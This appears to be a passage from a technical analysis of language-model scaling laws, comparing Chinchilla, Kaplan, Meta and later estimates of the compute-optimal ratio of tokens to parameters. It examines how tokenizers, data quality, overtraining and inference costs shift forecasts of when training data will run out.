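The last row shows a discrepancy in Epoch's published figures. Epoch's summary of the study puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, but 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP corresponds to the roughly 400 trillion at which stock and demand meet in the paper's projection. Inverting Equation 3 gives C = 0.3 × D², or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 300 trillion tokens. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that level about five months before they reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

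### The square-root rule

Training tokens grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fourfold a year, tokens double. Fivefold growth in compute means 2.2-fold growth in tokens, and threefold growth means 1.7-fold.

Under the same rule, a compute estimate that is too high by a factor of 10 gives a token estimate that is too high by a factor of only 3.2. The exhaustion date is no more accurate, though, because tokens also grow more slowly than compute, so the smaller error takes just as long to make up. If compute grows fourfold each year, a tenfold error in compute shifts the date by about 1.7 years, whether the date is calculated in FLOP or in tokens.

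The documentation of Epoch's database of AI models makes it possible to say how large such errors might be. Epoch AI's *Estimation* assigns each entry one of three confidence levels, each with a 90% interval. The last two columns of this table apply the square-root rule and fourfold annual growth to those intervals:

| Confidence level | Error in compute, up to | Error in tokens, up to | Shift in date, up to |
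|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 1.7× | 0.8 years |
| Likely | 10× | 3.2× | 1.7 years |
| Speculative | 31× | 5.6× | 2.5 years |

These shifts apply when a forecaster starts from a single model whose compute estimate is wrong. An average over many models would be less sensitive to such errors, unless the estimates were all wrong in the same direction.

### Guessing the size of undisclosed datasets

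Leading developers rarely publish the size of their datasets. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, training compute or dataset construction, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's recent disclosure about its Claude models was about compute. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish acknowledged that even this disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively.

Villalobos and colleagues used Equation 3 to estimate the undisclosed dataset sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They assumed about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute for each model and the Chinchilla ratio, and got about 13 trillion tokens. They left this estimate out of their data on past growth and used it only to check their starting point. The largest datasets with known sizes had around 10 trillion tokens, so the two undisclosed datasets were probably of the same order of magnitude.

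That is a reasonable use of the formula, but the guesses can't serve as evidence for it. A dataset size calculated from compute with Equation 3 will always match Equation 3 perfectly, regardless of how much data the developer actually used. Adding such guesses to a list of past dataset sizes would also make the historical projection agree more closely with the compute-based one than the real data justify.

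GPT-4 shows how much these token estimates depend on their inputs. Epoch AI now puts its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which lowers the formula's result from 13 trillion tokens to 8.4 trillion. In its documentation, Epoch cites the GPT-4 figure as an example of a speculative estimate because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Taken at face value, the interval for speculative estimates gives a range of 1.5 trillion to 47 trillion tokens.

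The choice of scaling rule matters just as much. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated that GPT-4 would have needed about 28 trillion tokens under the scaling laws for dense models. It gave 2 trillion as a more realistic figure, based on a sparse model that Google had trained on far less text relative to its size.

The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* reports a leaked industry analysis that gave a figure of about 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4. This matches Villalobos and colleagues' guess, probably by chance. The leak described a sparse model, to which Equation 3 doesn't directly apply, and its token count included repeated passes over the same text. Villalobos and colleagues also assumed more than twice the compute that Epoch now estimates.

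A real test of Equation 3 requires a model whose developer has disclosed both its parameter count and its number of training tokens. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google trained the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, on 13 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For that much compute, Equation 3 gives only 2.6 trillion tokens, a fifth of the actual number. But Gemma 2 is a small model, and developers have the most reason to overtrain small models.

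Llama 3.1 405B is a fairer test because it was among the largest models of its time. For Epoch's estimate of its training compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the formula gives 11 trillion tokens, and Meta used 15 trillion. If token demand doubles every year, an error of that size moves the date when training data runs out by about five months.

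## Whether the optimal ratio stays the same at larger scale

Villalobos and colleagues apply 20 tokens per parameter to every future run. The experiments behind that ratio stopped at around 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that a run using the whole effective stock would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 5 million times as much as the largest of those experiments.

By the earlier derivation, the optimal number of tokens is proportional to C^b and the tokens-per-parameter ratio is proportional to C^(2b−1), where b = α/(α+β). The ratio stays constant if b = 0.50. If b = 0.53, it rises by 15% with each tenfold increase in compute, and a 5-million-fold increase multiplies it by 2.5. Changing b by 0.01 changes the projected number of tokens at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 17%.

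Chinchilla was a coarse test of the ratio at about 50 times the compute of the largest experiments. It used 20 tokens per parameter and Gopher used about 1, so Chinchilla's better results can't show whether 20 is better than 10 or 40. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale. A ratio of about 20 is still the usual rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it, with the warning that it minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget.

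### Estimates of the exponent

The 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues had b = 0.27. A developer following it with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this at 10²¹ FLOP by training a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to their optimum, and one of 4.7 billion, the optimal size under the older law. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model trained on about 60 billion tokens and the larger one on about 35 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

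Part of the error came from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, and a model does best when this schedule ends when training does. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its models, however long they trained. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that losses recorded partway through such a schedule are too high, which made short runs look worse than they should have and favoured larger models.

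Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that their law could not hold indefinitely. Above a certain amount of compute, it predicts a lower loss than a model could reach with so little text. They estimated that amount at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla's training used about that much compute, so even by their own estimate, the law offers no guidance for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

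The three methods in the Chinchilla paper gave b = 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. The third value came from the badly fitted loss formula, and the paper reported an interval of 0.542 to 0.543 for it. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and got 0.487, with a standard error of 0.018. They calculate that such a narrow interval would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had a little over 400. Most of the disagreement between the three methods was therefore a fitting error, and the corrected value is compatible with a ratio that rises slowly, falls slowly or stays the same.

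The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters may rise with scale. In the same experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly at higher compute budgets, so projections from their smallest runs differed from those from their largest. If this slowing continues, future models should be smaller than projected from the fitted line and should train on more text. The researchers left this question to later work.

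*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an independent estimate on newer data. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. It looked for the best model size at each budget, as Hoffmann's team had done in its fixed-budget experiments, and found b = 0.53. For the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta planned to use on its largest model, the law predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

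The constants Meta published don't reproduce this prediction of 16.55 trillion tokens. With those constants, D = 0.29 × C^0.53 gives only 10.5 trillion at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rounding explains part of the gap, but even the largest constants that would round to 0.29 and 0.53 give 14.3 trillion. The prediction is probably the better guide, because Meta used it to choose the size of its model.

Meta's exponent of 0.53 is close to the Chinchilla results. It is just above the 80% interval from the second Chinchilla method, which runs from 0.483 to 0.529.

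### Tokens at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

For the laws based on the loss formula, the optimal number of tokens comes from the equation for D derived earlier. With the constants from the 2024 refit, it gives

(762.9/167.6)^1.401 × (8.33 × 10²⁷)^0.4874 = 8.36 × 4.06 × 10¹³ = 3.39 × 10¹⁴

or 339 trillion tokens. The constants printed in the Chinchilla paper (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) give

(115.0/138.2)^1.613 × (8.33 × 10²⁷)^0.5484 = 0.744 × 2.05 × 10¹⁵ = 1.52 × 10¹⁵

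or about 1,520 trillion.

Projecting tokens with Meta's law requires only a starting point and an exponent. Increasing compute from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP multiplies it by 1,316, and 1,316^0.53 is 45, so 16.55 trillion tokens become 745 trillion. The first two Chinchilla methods work the same way, with starting points in the Chinchilla paper's tables of 216 trillion tokens at 1.30 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the first and 292 trillion at 1.75 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the second.

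Under Kaplan's law, the optimal number of training tokens is 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the run takes 5.8 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days.

| Law | b | Tokens at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.27 | 4.6 trillion | 0.003 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | 0.487 | 339 trillion | 14 |
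| Fixed ratio of 20 | 0.50 | 408 trillion | 20 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, first method | 0.50 | 424 trillion | 22 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, second method | 0.51 | 499 trillion | 30 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 0.53 | 745 trillion | 67 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, third method, unrounded | 0.544 | 1,150 trillion | 159 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, third method, as printed | 0.548 | 1,520 trillion | 278 |

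The last two rows differ only in rounding. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise constants in the Chinchilla paper's source files, including β = 0.2849 instead of 0.28. Using the rounded constants raises the projection by a third. Meta's printed constants would give 471 trillion tokens instead of 745 trillion.

Kaplan's law can be discarded because it projects only 4.6 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on more than three times as many with a thousandth of the compute. The third Chinchilla method can also be discarded because it is inconsistent with its own data. The projections from the remaining laws range from 339 trillion to 745 trillion tokens, a factor of 2.2.

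Whether the optimal ratio changes with scale has a moderate effect on the exhaustion date. With a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, demand reaches 300 trillion tokens at 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The refit raises that figure to 3.9 × 10²⁸, and Meta's law lowers it to 9 × 10²⁷. If compute grows fourfold a year, the refit delays the date by about three months and Meta's law brings it forward by nine or ten.

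The uncertainty within each law is of similar size. If the refit is taken as exact at 10²² FLOP and only b varies over its 80% interval, the projection at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP ranges from roughly 240 trillion to 480 trillion tokens.

Loss measurements from small runs are a poor way to tell whether the optimal ratio changes with scale, because loss changes so little near the optimum. If the refit is right but a developer divides 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP according to Meta's law, the predicted loss is only 0.0008 above the minimum. But the developer could have reached the same loss with a fifth less compute, which would save a lot of money on a run of that size. Large developers therefore have a reason to measure the ratio on their own data, as Meta did. However, Meta also found that its curves became flatter at higher budgets and that small departures from the optimum hardly mattered.

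### Errors in counting parameters

Counting parameters differently can also change the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues tried three sets of parameter counts, and with each one the best ratio fell slightly with scale, by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute. If that decline continued from Chinchilla's compute to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the ratio would fall from 20 to between 14 and 17, close to the 14 from the refit. The uncertainty is large enough that the true trend could be flat.

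Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but kept it constant across scales. Adding a constant to every count made the ratio rise with scale, and subtracting a constant made it fall.

Such errors arise easily from embeddings, the table in which a model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The table accounts for about 16 million of the 44 million parameters in the smallest model in the Chinchilla experiments, and 165 million of the 16 billion in the largest. Leaving the table out of the count shrinks the smallest model by more than a third and the largest by 1%, which changes the slope of any line fitted through them.

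The effect on a forecast can be large. When Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, their estimate of α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With β at 0.37, b would range from 0.35 to 0.57.

Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts, and most of their models were small. Two studies from 2024, one by Pearce and Song and one by Porian and colleagues, attribute part of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws to this kind of counting choice. The low exponent of 0.27 is thus mainly a result of how Kaplan and colleagues trained their models and counted parameters, and we can learn little from it about language data.

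### When model size and data interact

Chinchilla's loss formula adds a term for parameters to a term for text, so it assumes that an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss of a small model exactly as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at Meta in *Skaling* and found that more text helps large models more.

Their main evidence comes from Farseer, a collection of training runs that Houyi Li and colleagues published in 2025. It covers 404 combinations of model size and dataset size, from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and from 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. Li's team had proposed a formula with nine constants, in which the effect of text depends on the size of the model. Videau and colleagues add only one constant, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

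L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. A value below 1 means that parameters and text reinforce each other, and the Farseer runs give k = 0.41. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest where the expression in brackets is lowest, so the equation for the best split is the same as before. But fitting k too changes the values of A, B, α and β, which changes the best ratio.

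Videau and colleagues fitted several formulas to the Farseer runs with less compute and used them to predict the losses of the 112 runs with the most. The average error was 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula, 0.8% for Li's and 0.6% for their own new formula. Li's formula did worse in some of their other tests, though they note that it is hard to fit and that this may account for part of its errors.

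They also estimated the best ratio without choosing any such formula. They fitted a smooth surface to the measured losses and looked for the points where 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1% more tokens, which is where the split is best. The ratio fell as C^(−0.14) with one smoothing method and as C^(−0.15) with another. Their own formula gives an exponent of −0.11, and the Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same runs, gives +0.03.

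The Chinchilla formula, extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (about the compute of GPT-4), gives an optimal ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the other estimates give 20 to 40. All the estimates use the same training runs, so the whole difference comes from the formula.

This does not confirm the ratio of 20. Videau and colleagues describe 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as one order of magnitude beyond the data, but the largest run in the Farseer grid took 4.1 × 10²¹, about 5,000 times less. Even the few larger runs they kept for testing took at most about 7 × 10²². The trends also just happen to pass through 20 to 40 as they fall from between 75 and 250 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOP, far above Chinchilla's ratio, to between 6 and 17 at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At that larger scale, they imply 230 trillion to 380 trillion training tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 2,000 trillion.

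The trend reverses on other data. Videau and colleagues also trained 134 models of their own on a mixture of 60% filtered web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics. When fitted to their runs, the new formula predicts that the best ratio rises roughly as C^0.07. Between 10²¹ and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the ratio falls by a factor of about seven under the Farseer trend, but rises by a factor of almost four under the trend from their runs. On the original Chinchilla runs, k is 0.77, and the new formula predicts about as well as the old one.

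The level of the ratio also depends on which training runs the formula is fitted to. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gives about 23 tokens per parameter when fitted to the Chinchilla runs and about 260 when fitted to Farseer. That budget is well inside the range of both sets of experiments, so extrapolation can't explain the gap. The two collections differ in text, model design and training settings. Videau and colleagues warn that the choice of learning rate and batch size alone can shift the apparent optimum, so the gap can't be attributed to the text.

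### The case for a constant ratio

Forecasters would not have to measure the exponents so precisely if theory could determine them. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that α and β are both one third for all current language models. If they are right, b is exactly 0.50 and the optimal ratio does not change with scale.

The argument for text concerns softmax, the last step of a language model, which turns the model's scores into probabilities. As predictions become more confident, the training signal through softmax weakens, and the loss falls as training time to the power of −1/3. A model that makes one pass through its data processes new text at every step, so the same exponent applies to tokens.

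The argument for parameters is that error falls with both width and depth. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and the resulting interference falls as 1/width. Each layer also corrects the output a little, and averaging over more layers reduces the error as 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, is roughly 12 × width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of width, so both errors fall as 1/N^(1/3).

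The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is compatible with exponents of one third. Its α of 0.348 is less than one standard error from a third, and its β of 0.366 is less than two standard errors from it. Liu and Gore also find that formulas with exponents of one third fit both the Chinchilla and the Farseer runs well, after excluding Chinchilla models with too little training. They call their work a position paper and say that the hypothesis needs more verification.

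Two analyses of the Farseer runs disagree. Liu and Gore conclude that the best model size grows with the square root of compute, which implies a constant ratio. Videau and colleagues find a falling ratio in the same data, using two methods that don't assume any exponents. The formula with fixed exponents also assumes that its terms don't interact, which the Farseer runs seem to contradict. Liu and Gore expect these interactions to become unimportant in large, well-trained models. If they are right, the ratio falls only among small models and should level off, but nobody has published a set of runs large enough to check.

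Even if the ratio is constant, it may not be 20 tokens per parameter. In this theory, the ratio is found by dividing the data coefficient by the parameter coefficient and cubing the result. Both coefficients depend on the text and the model design, and a 10% change in either one changes the ratio by about 30%. The theory would justify extrapolating a ratio measured on a developer's own data, but not using Chinchilla's ratio for every developer.

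### How data quality changes the ratio

The loss formula can explain why Bi and colleagues found that better text lowers the ratio. If a model learns more from each token, the data term shrinks, and the developer should shift compute from tokens to parameters. With the exponents from the 2024 refit, reducing B by 10% lowers the best ratio by 26% and the number of tokens by 14%. This calculation assumes better text changes only B, though it could change the exponents too.

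Filtering may also become less strict as training runs grow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP on web text filtered in different ways. The best method ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and needed 4.7 times less compute than unfiltered text to reach the same results. Models did best on the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the projected optimum at 10²³ FLOP was the top 30%.

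Better filters raise the quality of the text in a dataset of a given size, which should lower the optimal ratio. Larger runs make more of the available text worth using, including weaker text, which should raise the ratio. A forecaster has to consider both effects, but neither has a reliable estimate at frontier scale.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* credits the model's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger-scale training, yet its scaling law gives a higher optimal ratio of tokens to parameters than Chinchilla's. Data quality doesn't explain why Meta's ratio is higher.

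### How tokenizers change the ratio

The amount of text in a token varies with the tokenizer, so a ratio measured in tokens does too. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*. They trained 988 models that group the bytes of a text into units, whose average length can be set from 1 to 12 bytes (in plain English text, one byte is nearly always one character). Another 320 models used conventional tokenizers or single characters.

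The best ratio was close to 60 bytes of English text per parameter at every token length tested, but the equivalent number of tokens varied widely. With single characters as tokens, it was about 60 tokens per parameter. With Llama 3's tokenizer, which averaged 4.57 bytes per token on the study's data, it was 13. With a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token and averages 6.16 bytes per token, it was fewer than 10.

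Other languages had different best ratios: 58 bytes per parameter for French, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian. Cyrillic letters take two bytes each in the standard encoding, so a byte of Russian carries less information than a byte of English. To test this explanation, Limisiewicz and colleagues doubled the length of English text by inserting meaningless bytes, and the best ratio rose from 62 to 91.

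Differences in tokenizers can't explain the high ratio in Meta's scaling law. At about 4 characters per token, 41 tokens per parameter is more than 160 characters per parameter, well over twice what Limisiewicz and colleagues found with the same tokenizer. Their runs used no more than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the difference could come from scale, data or training settings.

A ratio in bytes changes the conversion slightly. If ρ is the number of bytes per parameter and T the number of bytes per token, the 6ND rule gives

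tokens = √(ρC/(6T))

bytes of text = √(ρCT/6)

With ρ = 60 and T = 4.57, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs 331 trillion tokens. The power law that Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted to their conventional tokenizers gives 288 trillion. The uncertainty in its exponent alone puts the range at roughly 170 trillion to 490 trillion.

Longer tokens reduce the number of tokens a training run needs but increase the amount of text it needs, because the same compute can process more text. Moving from 4.57 to 6.16 bytes per token lowers demand by 14% in tokens and raises it by 16% in bytes. The stock of text shrinks by 26% when counted in the longer tokens. If demand doubles every year, the change would bring exhaustion forward by two or three months, but a forecaster who updated only the demand side would expect the text to last longer. Developers may instead use shorter tokens, since Limisiewicz and colleagues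 found that the best token length decreases slowly as compute grows.

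## Adding a factor for overtraining

Equation 3 leaves out the compute needed to run the finished model, which is about 2N FLOP for each input or output token. Halving the number of parameters halves this compute for as long as the model is in use. Training on more text can make up for the smaller size, so many developers accept a longer training run to get a model that takes less compute to use.

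Researchers call a model overtrained when it is trained on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, although the extra text normally makes it better. The overtraining factor, k, is the model's ratio of tokens to parameters divided by the compute-optimal ratio. If the optimal ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 100 tokens per parameter has k = 5.

### How k changes the number of tokens

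An overtrained model has 20k tokens per parameter, so N = D/(20k). The 6ND rule then becomes C = 6D²/(20k), and solving for D gives

D = √(20kC/6)

At the same training compute, fivefold overtraining therefore multiplies the number of tokens by √5, or about 2.2, rather than 5, and divides the number of parameters by the same factor. With 100-fold overtraining, the number of tokens rises tenfold. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, the compute-optimal choice is 41 trillion tokens and 2 trillion parameters. The formula gives 91 trillion tokens and 0.9 trillion parameters for k = 5, and 408 trillion tokens and 0.2 trillion parameters for k = 100.

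Solving for compute instead gives C = 0.3 × D²/k, so with overtraining by a factor of k, demand reaches any given number of tokens with 1/k as much compute. The last column of this table is based on compute growing fourfold a year.

| k | Tokens at the same compute | Compute at which demand reaches 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Exhaustion comes earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | – |
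| 2 | 1.4× | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 0.5 years |
| 5 | 2.2× | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 3.2× | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 years |
| 100 | 10× | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 years |

A constant k shifts the demand curve once and doesn't make it steeper. Demand grows faster only while k itself is rising.

### What a smaller model costs to train

The loss formula shows how much extra training a smaller model needs. With the constants from the 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, an overtrained model that reaches the same loss as a compute-optimal one compares with it as follows:

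| k | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72× | 1.4× | 1.04× |
| 5 | 0.50× | 2.5× | 1.25× |
| 10 | 0.40× | 4.0× | 1.6× |
| 100 | 0.23× | 23× | 5.4× |

Moderate overtraining is worth the extra training compute. A developer can halve a model's size with 25% more training compute, and the smaller model saves compute overall once it has processed about 1.5 times as many tokens in use as the compute-optimal model would have needed for training. But going from k = 10 to k = 100 shrinks the model by only about another 40% and more than triples the training compute.

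The last row is probably too optimistic. With k = 100, a model trains on 2,000 tokens per parameter, well outside the range of ordinary scaling experiments. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling at every ratio they tried, although only the smallest model went beyond 1,000. But the Chinchilla formula, when fitted only to the runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, overestimated how much the longest runs would gain from their extra text.

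### Including the cost of use

Sardana and colleagues turned this trade-off into a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. The new law fixes the loss and looks for the lowest total compute over the model's lifetime:

minimise 6ND + 2NI

Here I is the number of tokens the model will read and write in use, which the developer has to estimate before training.

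In the paper's main example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Running that model would take 2 × 13 billion × 2 trillion, or 5.2 × 10²² FLOP. Running a model with 7 billion parameters would take only 2.8 × 10²², a saving of 2.4 × 10²². Training the smaller model to the same loss takes about 0.7 × 10²² more than training the larger one, so the net saving is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total for training and use.

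Training a smaller model on more text saves more compute the more the model is used. If a model must match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio and process 10 trillion tokens in use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which lowers total compute by 28%. The Chinchilla ratio remains close to optimal for models that process far fewer tokens in use than in training.

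Sardana and colleagues solved for N and D numerically, because the equations have no general closed-form solution. The overtraining factor, however, has a simple one. Let R be the compute for running the model divided by the compute for training it, or 2NI/(6ND). Adding 1% to the parameters raises both costs by 1%, while adding 1% to the tokens raises only the training cost. At the optimum, the extra parameters must therefore lower the loss by 1 + R times as much as the extra tokens:

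α × A/N^α = (1 + R) × β × B/D^β

With R = 0, this is the Chinchilla condition from before. Overtraining by k at fixed compute multiplies the left side by k^(α/2) and the rest of the right side by k^(−β/2), so

k = (1 + R)^(2/(α+β))

The exponent is 2.8 with the constants from the refit. If running a model takes a quarter as much compute as training it, the best k is 1.9. If the two are equal, the best k is 7, and if running the model takes twice as much, it is 22. The best k reaches 100 only when running the model takes more than four times as much compute as training it. The original Chinchilla constants, which Sardana and colleagues used, give a larger exponent of 3.2 and therefore somewhat more overtraining.

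Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a rough idea of R by comparing OpenAI's reported output of about 36 trillion tokens a year with the roughly 10 trillion tokens of a typical training run. Processing a token in training takes about three times as much compute as in inference, so training and inference used compute of the same order of magnitude. The analysis concludes that AI developers should devote similar amounts of compute to both, assuming they can shift compute between the two while keeping performance constant. If that were true of each model, the formula would give k = 7, close to the factor of 5 that Villalobos and colleagues consider reasonable. But 36 trillion tokens is a company-wide total, and R is lower for any one model if customers use several of the company's models.

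Counting money instead of FLOP strengthens the case for small models. Chips usually do less useful work per second when generating text, because they have to produce tokens one after another. Sardana and colleagues assume a utilisation of 50% for training and only 1% for generation. With 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal model of 70 billion parameters needs 1.3% more lifetime compute than the alternative that needs the least, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one. This result depends heavily on the 1% figure, and a provider with higher utilisation during generation would have less reason to overtrain.

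### The profit model in the 2024 paper

In Sardana and colleagues' law, use is a fixed number. In reality, a better or cheaper model attracts more customers. In an appendix, Villalobos and colleagues sketch a model of a developer that takes this into account when choosing the size of its model, the amount of training text and the price:

maximise I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

subject to 6ND + 2NI = C₀

where I = I₀ × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^(−r) × P^(−h)

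The first line is the developer's profit. The developer sells I tokens at a price P, measured in the same units as compute. Producing each token takes 2N units of compute, and training takes 6ND. In the second line, training and use share one compute budget, C₀.

The third line gives demand. The expression in brackets is the avoidable part of the loss, and r measures how strongly demand responds to it. With r = 7, lowering this avoidable part by 10% roughly doubles the number of tokens sold. The exponent h is the price elasticity. With h = 1, customers spend the same amount whatever the price. With h = 2, halving the price quadruples the tokens sold and doubles revenue. I₀ sets the overall size of the market.

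Villalobos and colleagues choose h above 1 so that lower prices bring in more revenue. They choose r of at least about 7 because the avoidable loss of a compute-optimal model falls as C^(−0.15), so demand must respond at least that strongly for profit to grow with training compute. The 0.15 matches the original Chinchilla constants, but the appendix otherwise uses the refit constants, which give an exponent of 0.18 and a minimum r of 5.6.

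They report three settings:

| r | h | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | very close to the Chinchilla ratio |
| 7 | 2 | about 5-fold overtraining |
| 10 | 2.4 | overtraining that increases with compute, to around 100-fold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Fivefold overtraining moves the median exhaustion date from 2028 to 2027, and 100-fold overtraining moves it to 2025. In the fivefold case, Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to use up the stock with a training run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The formula gives 316 trillion tokens for a run of that size.

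The 100-fold result doesn't seem to follow from the equations as printed. The developer spends its whole budget, so profit is revenue minus a constant, I × P − C₀, and maximising profit means maximising revenue. If s stands for (h − 1)/r, the best ratio of running compute to training compute is

R = s × (1/α + 1/β) / (1 − s/α)

This ratio doesn't depend on the budget, so k can't increase with compute. For the first setting, it gives k = 1.3, which agrees with the paper. The other two settings have almost the same s (0.143 and 0.140), and both give a k of about 11. The published curves may come from code that differs from the printed equations. Under the printed equations, 100-fold overtraining would require a price elasticity of about 2.7 with r = 7 and 3.4 with r = 10.

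The 100-fold scenario also no longer fits the evidence. With k = 100, xAI's Grok 4 would have needed around 400 trillion tokens in 2025, or 290 trillion if half its compute went to reinforcement learning. The largest disclosed dataset in Epoch AI's table of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) up to July 2025 has 18 trillion. xAI could have used far more text than other developers, but nothing suggests that it used twenty times as much.

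### Evidence on demand

Sales data suggest that demand responds less to price than the two settings with heavy overtraining assume. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies how businesses use language models through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from many companies. Its most credible estimate uses daily price differences between providers of the same model and gives an elasticity just above one. That is close to the profit model's h = 1.1 setting, which leads to hardly any overtraining.

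The estimate covers only the short run, and Demirer and colleagues call it preliminary. Over several years, low prices could lead companies to build products that would otherwise not exist, making long-run demand more elastic. But switching between two providers of the same model is easy, so one might expect an unusually large response to price in these data. Other figures also suggest that many customers care about more than price. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, but they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025.

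The assumption that better models attract more demand looks sounder. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, while the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. Customers evidently moved to better models instead of paying less for the same capability.

Two of their other findings matter more for the largest runs. First, most use goes to models well below the frontier. In December 2025, 90% of OpenRouter tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on a capabilities index, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Second, the profit model assumes a developer sells one model, but real developers sell several sizes, and the incentive to overtrain is strongest for the sizes that handle the most tokens.

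Users also move to newer models quickly. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. A model with a short commercial life has less time to earn back the cost of extra training. The profit model leaves out competition from newer models, since demand in it depends only on the quality and price of the developer's own language model.

### Overtraining in released models

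The Llama 3 models show how much overtraining can vary within one family. Meta trained all of them on about 15 trillion tokens, so the smaller models have higher ratios. The figures below come from Epoch AI, except those for Llama 3 8B, which are calculated from its size and token count. All the models are dense.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 19 | 1.0 |
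| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 7 × 10²³ | 1,875 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 214 | 11 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 26 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 39 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 235 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 248 | 12 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (2025) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 438 | 22 |

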